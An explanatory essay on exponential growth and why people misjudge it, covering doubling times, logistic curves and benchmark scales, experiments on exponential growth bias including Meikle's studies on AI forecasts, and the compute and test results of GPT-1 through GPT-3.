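# Exponential growth in AI capabilities and why people fail to extrapolate it: from GPT-1 to GPT-4 and after

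## What exponential growth is and how AI progress is measured

In June 2018 OpenAI published GPT-1, a program that could continue a passage of text. It interested few people outside research. In March 2023 the company released GPT-4, which could write working software and pass many professional examinations. Most observers, including many specialists in artificial intelligence (AI), had not expected a program to do this so soon. Yet some of the quantities behind the improvement, especially the computation used to train each model, had grown at a fairly steady rate for years. Psychologists use the term exponential growth bias for people's tendency to underestimate quantities that grow this way. Researchers still dispute how far that bias explains the surprise at GPT-4 and whether the growth will continue, largely because they choose different things to measure.

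### Doubling times and straight lines

A quantity grows exponentially if it grows by the same factor in each equal period. It then has a fixed doubling time, d, and its value at time t follows from its starting value, x0:

x(t) = x0 · 2^(t/d)

The exponent t/d is the number of doublings. A quantity that starts at 10 and doubles every year reaches 20 after one year, 40 after two and 80 after three. Exponential growth can be fast or slow, although in everyday speech "exponential" often just means fast. Savings at 2% interest grow exponentially, with a doubling time of about 35 years.

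Suppose an observer has only two measurements, 10 at the start and 40 two years later. A straight line through the two points rises by 15 a year. If the observer instead assumes that the quantity grows by a constant factor, the doubling time is one year, because the quantity quadrupled, or doubled twice, in two years.

| Years from the start | Straight line | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
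| 1 | 25 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 4 | 70 | 160 |
| 6 | 100 | 640 |
| 10 | 160 | 10,240 |

Both projections fit the two measurements exactly, and between the measurements the straight line is higher. After the second measurement the exponential is higher, reaching a little over twice the line's value in year 4 and 64 times the line's value in year 10. Each doubling adds as much as the quantity had reached by then, so anyone who extends the past average yearly gain will project far too little growth.

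An ordinary chart shows the exponential column badly, because the last value squashes all the earlier ones against the bottom. A logarithmic axis solves this by giving equal heights to equal factors: the step from 10 to 20 takes up as much room as the step from 5,120 to 10,240. Taking the logarithm of both sides of the formula turns the curve into a straight line:

log₂ x(t) = log₂ x0 + t/d

The line rises by one unit, or one doubling, in every period of length d. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and a bend means the growth rate has changed.

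If a measure consistently overstates a quantity by a factor of two, the true quantity reaches each level one doubling time later than the chart suggests. An error in the doubling time distorts a forecast much more. Over ten years, a quantity that doubles every 12 months grows by a factor of 1,024, while one that doubles every 15 months grows by a factor of 256.

### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

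Few things in nature double for long. Bacteria run out of nutrients, and a virus runs out of people to infect. The standard description of growth towards a limit is the logistic equation, which goes back to the nineteenth-century Belgian mathematician Pierre François Verhulst:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

Here P is the quantity, r its growth rate and K the ceiling. *Measuring the worldwide spread of COVID-19 using a comprehensive modeling method* fits this equation to each country's confirmed cases to estimate r and K. While P is small compared with K, the bracket is almost 1, so the equation reduces to dP/dt ≈ rP, which is exponential growth. The curve reaches its inflection point at half the ceiling, where the gain per year is largest. After that the gains shrink and the curve levels off, forming a stretched S.

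The next table sets the exponential from the earlier example beside two S-curves with the same starting value and the same r.

| Years from the start | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 | 39 |
| 4 | 160 | 158 | 139 |
| 6 | 640 | 602 | 393 |
| 8 | 2,560 | 2,040 | 721 |
| 10 | 10,240 | 5,062 | 912 |

An observer who measures 150 in year 4, with a margin of error of 10%, cannot tell which of the three curves the quantity is on. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the inflection point by only 3.3 years, from about year 6.6 to year 10, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings.

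Epidemiologists have met this problem with real data. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) concluded that no one can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic while it is still spreading. They found that prediction is reliable for a short period, after which the possible paths diverge extremely fast. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, reports that the estimate of the epidemic's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

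The Zika study also describes a partial remedy, which is to use biological information that the case counts alone could not supply. Mosquitoes become scarce in the region from May each year, so the turning point probably had to come before May 2016. Projections of the epidemic's final size were more accurate when the assumed turning point was closer to the real one. For AI, the comparable information would be about the supply of chips, electricity, money and training text.

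### Language models, loss and training compute

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. To write, the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the model over an enormous amount of text and keeps adjusting the parameters so that the tokens that actually came next receive higher probabilities.

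GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". "Generative" means that the model generates text, and "pre-trained" means that its developers train it on general text before adapting it to particular uses. A transformer is a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. OpenAI develops the GPT series, and competitors such as Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, build similar language models.

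Loss is the usual measure of how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed, and researchers average it over a long text. With natural logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives 0. Loss therefore cannot fall below zero, and on real text its minimum is above zero because no reader could predict every word a writer will choose.

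Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, in units of FLOP (floating-point operations). *ScAn-Bench* (2026) sets out the common rule of thumb. Each parameter accounts for about 2 operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and the adjustment afterwards takes about twice as many, for a total of 6. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens thus takes roughly

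6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

The largest training runs of 2025 probably exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP, nearly a million times as much. *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of that international scientific assessment, gives this figure and adds that computing power has grown exponentially since 2012. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 analysis by the research organisation Epoch AI, which estimated that training compute for the leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year, doubling every five to six months.

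Compute is well suited to extrapolation because it has a true zero and its definition sets no maximum. But it is an input, so a chart of compute doesn't show what the resulting models can do. Loss is closer to a measure of capability, though someone outside the field would struggle to say how much a fall of 0.1 matters. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, compares loss to reaction time in people, which correlates weakly with intelligence, though nobody thinks that halving it makes a person twice as intelligent.

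### Benchmarks, and why the scale matters

Researchers test what a model can do with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, and usually report the percentage the model gets right. This score cannot grow exponentially for long because it cannot exceed 100%. The usable range is often narrower. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that guessing alone earns about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and that mistakes in the test can keep even a perfect model below 100%. When a test is too hard, models of different ability get the same score. GPT-1 and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable. When a test is too easy, good and excellent models get nearly the same high score, and the benchmark is called saturated.

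Ho and colleagues describe the relation between a model's capability, C, and its score on a benchmark of difficulty D with a logistic curve:

score = σ(α(C − D))

The function σ is an S-curve running from 0 to 1, and α sets how steep it is for a given benchmark. If α = 1 and models start three units below the benchmark's difficulty and gain one unit of capability a year, their yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. Someone who watched only the scores would see a slow start, a burst of progress and then a plateau, even though capability rose by the same amount every year.

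Ho and colleagues used the formula to work backwards from 1,324 benchmark scores, estimating the capabilities of 179 models and the difficulties of 38 benchmarks that best fitted those scores. Because many models had been tested on several of the same benchmarks, they could place easy and hard benchmarks on a single scale. The estimated capability of the best models rose in roughly a straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), although the method uses no information about dates. Epoch AI now publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has no maximum.

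Task length offers another unit. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the time horizon, meaning how long a task takes a skilled human if a model can complete it half the time. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicted the logarithm of this length fairly well (R² = 0.85), through the formula

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58).

A steady gain of 0.55 units a year in C therefore multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 each year, a doubling time of roughly 4 months. (The main text of the paper gives 5 months and a footnote gives 4; the formula supports the footnote.)

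So the same progress can look different on three measures. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 on this index and GPT-5, in its strongest setting, 2.65, a gain of 1.05 units. The formula converts that gain into a 48-fold increase in task length. On a hypothetical benchmark with difficulty 1.60 and α = 1, the score would rise from 50% to 74%.

A measure can show exponential growth only if its scale has a true zero. Without one, it makes no sense to say that a quantity grew by a certain factor, just as 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C. The index has no true zero, so it can rise steadily or speed up, but it has no doubling time. Epoch AI chose its current units so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, which puts GPT-5 15% higher. On the original scale of Ho and colleagues, the same gap is 35% or 46%, depending on the version of Sonnet. These percentages depend on the choice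 of scale and don't measure how much more capable GPT-5 is.

Even the line's straightness depends on an assumption. Lewis objects that the logistic curve in the formula fixes the distances between models, and that other curves would fit the scores about as well, though he concedes that using one would leave the broad picture much the same. He worries more that test designers choose new benchmarks on which current models differ, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them.

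Task length has a true zero, and *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats it as one of the few measures with natural units. The essay advises against extending trend lines for ordinary benchmarks. On a test of 300 problems, a gain of 20 percentage points might reflect a real advance in mathematics, or a single new skill that solves 60 similar problems.

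Lewis does not accept the exception. He argues that the time people need for a task rises exponentially with its difficulty, so steady gains in ability would show up as exponential gains in task length. He notes that the time horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If minutes measured capability directly, the gain from that one update would exceed all progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

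The example is an argument against treating minutes as units of intelligence, but a weaker one against using the measure more narrowly. An employer who wants to know when a model will be able to do a day's work on tasks like METR's needs a forecast in hours. For that purpose, the doubling time is the right thing to extrapolate, whatever it implies about capability in general.

METR's time horizons and Epoch AI's index both date from 2025, so observers in the GPT-3 years had neither chart. The index reconstructs earlier progress from scores that had accumulated over the years. A forecaster in 2020 had only compute, loss and a collection of benchmarks that might saturate soon after they appeared. Which quantities grew steadily from GPT-1 onwards, and which of them could someone at the time have extrapolated to predict what the next model would do?

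## Experiments on how people misjudge growth, 1975 to 2024

Even when a quantity grows steadily, most people are bad at judging how large it will become without a calculator. Psychologists began to measure this error in the 1970s, using invented pollution figures. Economists later looked for it in household finances, and the Covid-19 pandemic prompted a new round of experiments in 2020. Experiments about AI came in 2018, but they are weaker evidence of the error than their author concluded.

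### Pollution, loans and savings

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published what seems to be the first experiment on the subject. In one task, participants had to estimate by intuition the 1979 value of a pollution index that multiplied by about 2.7 every year from 1970 (3, 7, 20, 55 and so on). The correct answer was about 22,000, and 90% of participants gave less than half of that.

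In *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* (1978), Wagenaar and Timmers summed up the earlier results in a formula. If a quantity multiplies by c in each period, people expect it to grow by a factor of roughly c^(βt) after t periods instead of c^t, and β is typically below 0.2. If a quantity doubles every year, someone with β = 0.2 expects it to double every five years, and so to quadruple in a decade, when it will actually grow 1,024-fold. Showing people a longer stretch of the series did not improve their estimates.

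In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, participants made considerably smaller errors with falling series than with rising ones, whether they saw numbers or graphs. Even so, only about 25% of the participants who worked with numbers met the statistical norm. Many rising quantities can be restated as falling ones. For example, as a dollar buys more computation, the cost of each operation drops.

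Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the bias outside the laboratory. They used American surveys from 1977 and 1983 in which households estimated the total cost of repaying a $1,000 purchase in 12 monthly instalments, and then the interest rate this implied. A household that expects to repay $1,200 might divide the extra $200 by $1,000 and answer 20%. The true annual rate is about 35%, because the borrower owes the full $1,000 only in the first month. Households with larger errors borrowed more and saved less, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other differences between households.

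Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, report that 98% of people in those surveys underestimated the rate. They also explain that the question is a rough measure because it offered no reward for accuracy, the answer takes several steps of arithmetic, and people's ideas about typical interest rates affect their answers. Someone could get it wrong by forgetting that the debt shrinks every month.

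### Levy and Tasoff's formula

For their own experiment, Levy and Tasoff assumed that people take some of the compounding into account and neglect the rest. If one unit grows at a rate r per period, a person's perception of its value after t periods is

perceived value = (1 + αr)^t + (1 − α)rt

In this formula, a person estimates growth as if a share α of the interest earned further interest and the rest earned none. A person with α = 1 estimates growth correctly, while a person with α = 0 sees a straight line. The table applies the formula to a quantity that doubles every period (r = 100%).

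| Periods | α = 1 (correct) | α = 0.5 | α = 0 (straight line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 3,335 | 21 |

All three agree after one period, when nothing has compounded yet. This fits the evidence better than the older formula, which predicts errors from the first period, because about three quarters of Levy and Tasoff's participants answered a one-period question exactly right. The person with α = 0.5 expects exponential growth, but at 50% instead of 100%, and their estimate after 20 periods is too low by a factor of 314.

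The same α causes a smaller error when growth is slow. At 10% a period, one unit grows to 6.73 after 20 periods, while someone with α = 0.5 expects 3.65. Training compute for leading AI models has grown far faster than savings and loans usually do.

The size of the error also depends on the unit of time used to state the growth rate. If a quantity quadruples every year, it grows 1,024-fold in five years. A person with α = 0 expects a 16-fold increase when the rate is given as "300% a year", but only an 11-fold increase when it is given as "100% every six months". Levy and Tasoff note that shorter periods generally allow more compounding and therefore larger mistakes.

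Their experiment involved 569 members of a representative panel of American households. In one question, an asset worth $100 grows by 10% each period, and participants had to say how much a second asset, which does not grow, would have to be worth to match it after 20 periods. The answer is $673, while linear growth would give $300. Participants had a week to answer online, could use any tools, and earned 80 cents for each answer within 10% of the correct value.

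Levy and Tasoff estimated α for each person from ten such questions. A third of the participants had an α of zero, and only 4% were essentially correct. The median was 0.53 (the 0.6 in the paper's introduction is the mean). Education and age made no difference. The 6% who reported using a calculator online did much better, with a median α of 0.96, although they may have been more careful people to begin with. Levy and Tasoff then gave 185 participants a graph of how $100 grows, with an adjustable time span, but it had no effect. They also found that people with α = 1 had accumulated 55% to 90% more assets than comparable people with α = 0, though they caution that this is a correlation.

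### What reduced the bias during Covid-19

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* describes a March 2020 study that asked people how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the previous five days. The average estimates rose almost in a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. Correcting this mistake made people more willing to support distancing.

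Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, tested whether the wording of a question affects people's answers. During the first lockdown, 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or engineering, answered without calculators. Each student read about a country with 974 infections, where cases were described either as growing by 26% a day or as doubling every three days, which is nearly the same rate. Schonger and Sele asked some students how many cases there would be after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million.

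| Question | Growth given as 26% a day | Growth given as doubling every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| How many cases in 30 days? (correct: about 1 million) | Median 15,000; 90% too low | Median 256,000; 67% too low |
| How long until 1 million cases? (correct: 30 days) | Median 30 days; 42% too long | Median 30 days; 21% too long |

Stating a doubling time helped a great deal. In terms of Levy and Tasoff's formula, it raised the α that matches the median answer from about 0.3 to about 0.7. (*Intuition and exponential growth*, a companion paper, covers the students who had to estimate case numbers, so it is not an independent confirmation.)

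Asking when cases would reach a million helped even more. The misjudgement behind the median answer of 15,000 cases would have put the millionth case about 90 days away, but the median answer was 30 days. The medians were also close when cases grew by 9% a day or doubled every eight days. The correct time was then about 80 days, and the median answers were 90 and 80, so a lucky round number cannot fully explain the result. A person can therefore badly underestimate how large a quantity will become and still have a fair idea of when it will reach a given level.

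The same contrast appeared when Schonger and Sele asked about the benefit of slowing the disease from the faster rate to the slower one. Slowing it would have prevented about 985,000 infections in 30 days, but the median estimates were 8,600 and 82,000. It would also have delayed the millionth case by about 50 days, and the median estimates of that delay were 60 and 50 days. Knowing about exponential growth bias did not protect students from it, and Schonger and Sele say earlier attempts to teach people to avoid it had mixed success.

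A logarithmic axis is another possible remedy. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, 122 people each extrapolated 20 epidemic curves. They underestimated growth most on linear axes, particularly when the epidemic was already well advanced, and were much more accurate on logarithmic ones. Levy and Tasoff's graph may have failed to help for a different reason, since they suggest that some participants were already using calculators.

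### Meikle's six studies on AI

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, a doctoral dissertation at the University of Utah's business school, Meikle (2018) gave two reasons why people would be unprepared for AI. They would underestimate its progress because of exponential growth bias, and they would dismiss its unpleasant consequences because of motivated reasoning, the tendency to reach the conclusions one would like to be true. Meikle ran six studies with American participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay.

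In Study 1, 213 people estimated in September 2017 when machines would first do each of 12 tasks, or when they already had. By Meikle's account, machines had already done four of them. The median answer was 2020 for beating a human at matching images (done in 2015), beating a professional at poker (2017) and scanning legal documents for errors (2017). It was 2030 for identifying types of cancer (2016). Between 5% and 15% said machines would never do these tasks. The median was also 2030 for writing computer programs comparable to those of humans, which Meikle counted as arguably done.

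These answers show that the public didn't know about recent advances, which is not quite the same as misjudging growth. Someone who had never heard of Libratus, the program that beat four poker professionals in early 2017, could answer "2020" without thinking about growth. The cancer date is also debatable, because Meikle's main example is IBM's Watson system, which matched doctors' choice of treatment in 99% of 1,000 cases, a different task from identifying the type of cancer.

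**Study 2** is the most direct test of whether laypeople expect AI too late, and its results went against Meikle's hypothesis. He asked 388 laypeople questions from two earlier surveys of AI specialists. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Others estimated when a computer would pass a one-hour Turing test, meaning that a human questioner could not tell from its written answers whether they came from a machine. Everyone gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this happening.

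| Median answers | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence: laypeople | 2021 | 2040 | 2055 |
| High-level machine intelligence: experts | 2022 | 2045 | 2075 |
| Turing test: laypeople | 2020 | 2030 | 2050 |
| Turing test: experts | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |

Meikle had predicted that laypeople would give later dates than experts. They gave earlier dates in five of the six comparisons and the same date in the sixth. Elsewhere he gives the experts' 2045 as "2040-2050" and their first Turing-test date as 2022, but his prediction fails with those figures too. He did not have the experts' individual answers, so he could not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

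The comparison calls for caution because the experts answered between 2009 and 2013 and the laypeople in 2017, after several years of rapid progress. Experts surveyed again in 2017 might have given earlier dates. However, all 21 experts in the Turing-test survey had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and such people probably expect it sooner than most of their colleagues do. Meikle also points out that the experts may have been wrong, either because they saw the obstacles too clearly or because they wanted their own work to succeed. This fair objection applies equally to the original design, which treated expert opinion as the correct answer.

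Elsewhere in the dissertation, Meikle gives an example that fits his theory better. In a pilot study, 100 laypeople gave 2055 as the median year by which self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, had told him 2025 or 2030 and called himself more pessimistic than most experts. Human drivers still cover nearly all those miles in 2026, so the experts Russell had in mind expected the change too soon.

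**Study 3** measured the bias itself, without asking about AI. Each of 455 people imagined a bank deposit of $1 growing at one of six annual rates, saw its value after each of the first three years, and guessed what it would be worth after 20 and 40 years.

| Growth per year | Correct value after 20 years | Guessed too low, 20 years | Guessed too low, 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61.0% | 79.2% |
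| 25% | $86.74 | 79.5% | 87.7% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 97.6% | 100% |
| 100% | $1,048,576 | 92.3% | 94.9% |
| 250% | $76 billion | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 500% | $3.7 quadrillion | 98.6% | 94.5% |

At 10% growth, the median error after 20 years was $3.73, the same error a person would make by starting at $1 and adding ten cents every year to reach $3.00. At 50% growth, the median error was $3,285, which corresponds to a guess of about $40.

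Meikle measured accuracy in dollars, which made it almost inevitable that he would find people less accurate as growth speeds up. A person whose guesses are always half the correct value is off by $3.36 at 10% growth and by more than $500,000 at 100%. The share of people who guess too low is better evidence, and it stops rising at around 50% growth.

The dissertation's discussion chapter describes these results less reliably than its results section does. For 100% growth, it gives the average underestimate as 203% after 20 years and 1,487% after 40, but a positive guess can't be more than 100% too low. Meikle divided the shortfall by the guess instead of by the correct value. Dividing by the correct value makes the average guesses 67% and 94% too low. Most people were further off than these averages suggest, presumably because a few huge guesses pulled up the average. The median error after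 20 years was $1.03 million, so a typical guess was only about 2% of the correct value.

The chapter also calls the 61.0% result at 10% growth significant, though its p-value of 0.053 is slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. It treats growth of 50% to 100% a year as typical of computing power, but Meikle's own figure, a doubling about every two years, equals about 41% a year.

### Do people reject what they would rather not believe?

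In Study 4, Meikle asked 802 people to compare the intelligence of computers with either humans' or chimpanzees', and to choose a rate at which computers improve each year. He then showed them what their answers implied. Someone who said that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers, and that computers improve by 50% a year, learned that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years.

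On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement with these conclusions was 4.29 when computers were compared with humans and 4.54 when they were compared with chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen the three fastest rates, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. Meikle took the gap to mean that people accept the premises and reject an unwelcome conclusion. But all four averages are above the midpoint of the scale, so participants on average agreed slightly. Computers are also more likely to overtake chimpanzees than to overtake humans. Because intelligence has no scale with a true zero, people also had good reason to doubt a figure such as "600,000 times more intelligent".

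**Study 5** is a cleaner test. Meikle gave 639 people four predictions, for example that by 2060 machines would be able to do most tasks that humans do today. One group read only the predictions, another also read a pleasant consequence (people would be free to pursue their passions), and a third read an unpleasant one (mass unemployment). Average agreement was 4.16, 4.15 and 3.66 respectively. Adding a claim normally makes a statement less likely to be true, but the pleasant additions barely changed agreement. This favours Meikle's explanation, unless participants had other reasons to think unemployment less likely than freedom.

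**Study 6** combined the two biases. Its 909 participants read that machines would either help people in their jobs or replace them, and that the number of jobs affected would rise by 50,000, by 10% or by 50% each year. They then rated their agreement with a prediction that machines would help with, or take over, essentially all jobs by a certain year. Agreement was higher when machines would help people (4.09) than when they would replace them (3.48). It also fell slightly with faster growth, from 3.99 for 50,000 jobs a year to 3.76 for 10% and 3.63 for 50%.

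The difference between the growth-rate conditions is weak evidence about exponential growth bias, because the predicted year changed along with the rate. Participants in the slowest condition had to believe that machines would reach that point by 4516, and those in the fastest by 2055. Most people would find the 4516 date easier to accept, whatever they thought about growth. The 2055 date is also wrong, because 50,000 jobs in 2018, growing at 50% a year, would pass the total of 125 million in 2038.

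Meikle's main prediction for this study was that the two biases would reinforce each other, so that fast growth would reduce people's acceptance of unpleasant outcomes more than of pleasant ones. He did not find this effect (p = 0.282). He suggests that a larger sample might have revealed it, but with 909 people any such effect is probably small. Across the three studies, people were modestly reluctant to accept bad news, mostly by between 0.25 and 0.6 points on a seven-point scale.

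### The 2024 article

In 2024, Meikle and Bryan Bonner, who had chaired Meikle's dissertation committee, published the six-page article *Unaware and Unaccepting* in *Technology, Mind, and Behavior*. The dissertation included six studies. The article reports two experiments with several hundred participants, according to the University of Kansas press release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*.

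One finding in the release, that people reject unwelcome implications even when they chose the growth rate themselves, matches the design of Study 4. The release also quotes a question in which participants imagine that AI equals human intelligence in 20 years and rate how positive they feel about that future. This question appears in none of the six studies, so at least part of the material seems to be new. The release does not mention a comparison with experts like the one in Study 2.

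To illustrate exponential growth, Meikle asks in the release whether the reader would prefer a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and values the penny at more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much. A penny passes $184 billion after 45 doublings. Meikle probably confused the names of large numbers, but the error is an underestimate, as one would expect from the bias.

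### What the bias can explain about views of AI

The experiments are most relevant to people who know a growth rate and guess its result. Someone who hears that training compute quadruples every year will probably picture the models of five years from now as using far less than 1,024 times as much compute. Managers and officials who plan by intuition could make the same mistake. A calculator or a logarithmic chart removes most of the error.

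It is much harder to conclude from this that people expect powerful AI too late. Predicting when AI will match humans means estimating a date, which the Swiss students did well, and Meikle's laypeople gave earlier dates than the experts. But the students knew the starting number, the growth rate and the target. In AI, nobody knows how much computation a given ability requires, so two people who extrapolate the same trend correctly can still disagree by decades.

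The experiments also fix the future growth rate, which is uncertain in the real world. For example, the question in Meikle's third study sets the bank's interest rate at 100% a year for 40 years. Someone who forecasts less computation than a real trend implies may be neglecting compounding, or may expect a shortage of chips or electricity, and it is impossible to tell which from the forecast alone. Calling every forecast below the exponential biased assumes that the exponential will continue.

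This explanation is hardest to apply to specialists. They can do the arithmetic and they use logarithmic charts every day, yet many of them did not foresee GPT-4 either. Even with a perfect projection of training compute, they could not have worked out from it what the next models could do.

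## GPT-1 to GPT-3 and the discovery of scaling laws, 2018 to 2021

OpenAI built GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 to nearly the same design. The biggest changes were in the number of parameters and the amount of training text, so the three models come close to an experiment on the effect of extra computation. In January 2020, between GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI researchers published a formula that predicts a model's loss from its training compute. The formula worked well for GPT-3's loss, but it did not predict what GPT-3 would be able to do.

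### GPT-1: general text first, then one task at a time

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced GPT-1 in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained it in two stages because ordinary text is plentiful, while examples labelled for a particular task are scarce and expensive. The model first learned to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books, many of them romance, fantasy and adventure novels. The researchers then fine-tuned it separately for each task by continuing the training on labelled examples of that task.

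The model beat the previous best result on 9 of 12 tests. It chose the right ending for a short story 86.5% of the time, up from 77.6%, and correctly answered 59.0% of the questions in a set of English exams from Chinese schools, up from 53.3%. When the researchers skipped the first stage of training and used only the labelled examples, the average score on eight tests fell from 74.7 to 59.9.

OpenAI also tested GPT-1 on a few tasks before fine-tuning it. To find out whether a sentence was favourable, for instance, the researchers added "very" to the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Its results on these tasks improved steadily during the first stage of training, although nobody had trained it to do them.

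### GPT-2: no fine-tuning

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) followed up on that last observation in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, 13 times as many as GPT-1, and its training text came from 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. This time the researchers skipped fine-tuning and specified each task in the text they gave the model. To get a summary, for example, they put "TL;DR:" after an article.

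GPT-2 set records on seven of eight text-prediction tests but did poorly at most practical tasks. Its summaries scored barely higher than three sentences picked at random from the article. Its translations from French were far worse than those of the best comparable system, though the researchers were surprised that it could translate at all, because they had removed non-English pages from the training text and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. They judged that the model's performance without fine-tuning was still far from usable.

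People outside the field noticed GPT-2's writing more than its scores. OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that the model could write coherent paragraphs, and that the company would withhold the full version for fear of malicious use and release a much smaller one.

The researchers had trained four sizes of the model, so readers could already look for a trend. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the models scored 46.0%, 55.5%, 60.1% and 63.2%, from smallest to largest. Each doubling in size added about 6 points at first and about 3 at the end. Even the largest model could have learned more from its training text, because its predictions were still improving when training stopped.

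### GPT-3: examples in the prompt

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the model more than a hundred times larger and tested it in a new way, which they call the few-shot setting. The model receives text containing some solved examples of the task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case. Its parameters don't change, so any adjustment to the task has to happen while it processes the text.

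| | GPT-1 | GPT-2 | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | June 2018 | February 2019 | May 2020 |
| Parameters | 117 million | 1.5 billion | 175 billion |
| Training text | About 7,000 books | 8 million web pages | 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages |
| Training compute (FLOP) | About 10²⁰ | Perhaps 10²¹ | 3.15 × 10²³ |

The compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token, and only the GPT-3 figure is firm. The GPT-1 figure assumes that the books contained about a billion words, which the model went through 100 times. OpenAI did not publish how long it trained GPT-2, so that figure assumes 131 billion tokens, the usual amount for the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), which included models of about the same size.

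On these estimates, compute grew about 3,000-fold in under two years, doubling roughly every two months. Epoch AI later estimated that compute for leading models in general doubled every five to six months. A company can increase compute this fast only while its models are much smaller than it could afford to train. If the number of parameters had kept growing until March 2023 as fast as it did from GPT-1 to GPT-3, GPT-4 would have had several quadrillion of them, tens of thousands of times as many as GPT-3.

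### Comparing the three on the same tests

No test in the three papers covers all three models in the same way. The following table lists the main tests that GPT-3 shares with either GPT-1 or GPT-2.

| Test | GPT-1, fine-tuned | GPT-2 | GPT-3, no examples | GPT-3, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a story's ending (Story Cloze) | 86.5% | – | 83.2% | 87.7% |
| High-school reading exams (RACE-h) | 57.4% | – | 45.5% | 46.8% |
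| Does one sentence follow from another? (RTE) | 56.0% | – | – | 69.0% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | – | 63.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |
| Questions about a text (CoQA, F1 score) | – | 55 | 81.5 | 85.0 |
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | – | 4.1% | 14.6% | 29.9% |
| French to English (BLEU score) | – | 11.5 | 21.2 | 39.2 |
| What a pronoun refers to (Winograd) | – | 70.7% | 88.3% | 88.6% |

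GPT-1 scored 57.4% on the reading exams, while GPT-3, a model 1,500 times its size, scored 46.8%. GPT-1 did better because it was fine-tuned on labelled questions of exactly this kind, whereas GPT-3 had at most a handful in its prompt. By 2020 the best fine-tuned model scored 90.0% on the same exams, so GPT-3's lower score reflects the change of method. GPT-3's gain on RTE is impressive because it used only 32 examples and no fine-tuning.

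The comparison with GPT-2 is fairer, but which column of GPT-3 results to use depends on the row. GPT-2's developers described all their tests as zero-shot (without examples), but their prompts for translation and factual questions also contained examples. The like-for-like improvement on factual questions is therefore from 4.1% to 29.9%. The Winograd scores need caution because GPT-3's training text contained 132 of the 273 problems in another format, and its score was 2.6% lower on problems without such overlap.

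Brown and colleagues trained eight sizes of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same text, which makes the comparison much cleaner. Many abilities improved gradually with size. For example, about 80 Americans per model tried to distinguish short news articles written by people from ones written by the model. They were right 76% of the time with the smallest version and 52% with the largest, when guessing gives 50%.

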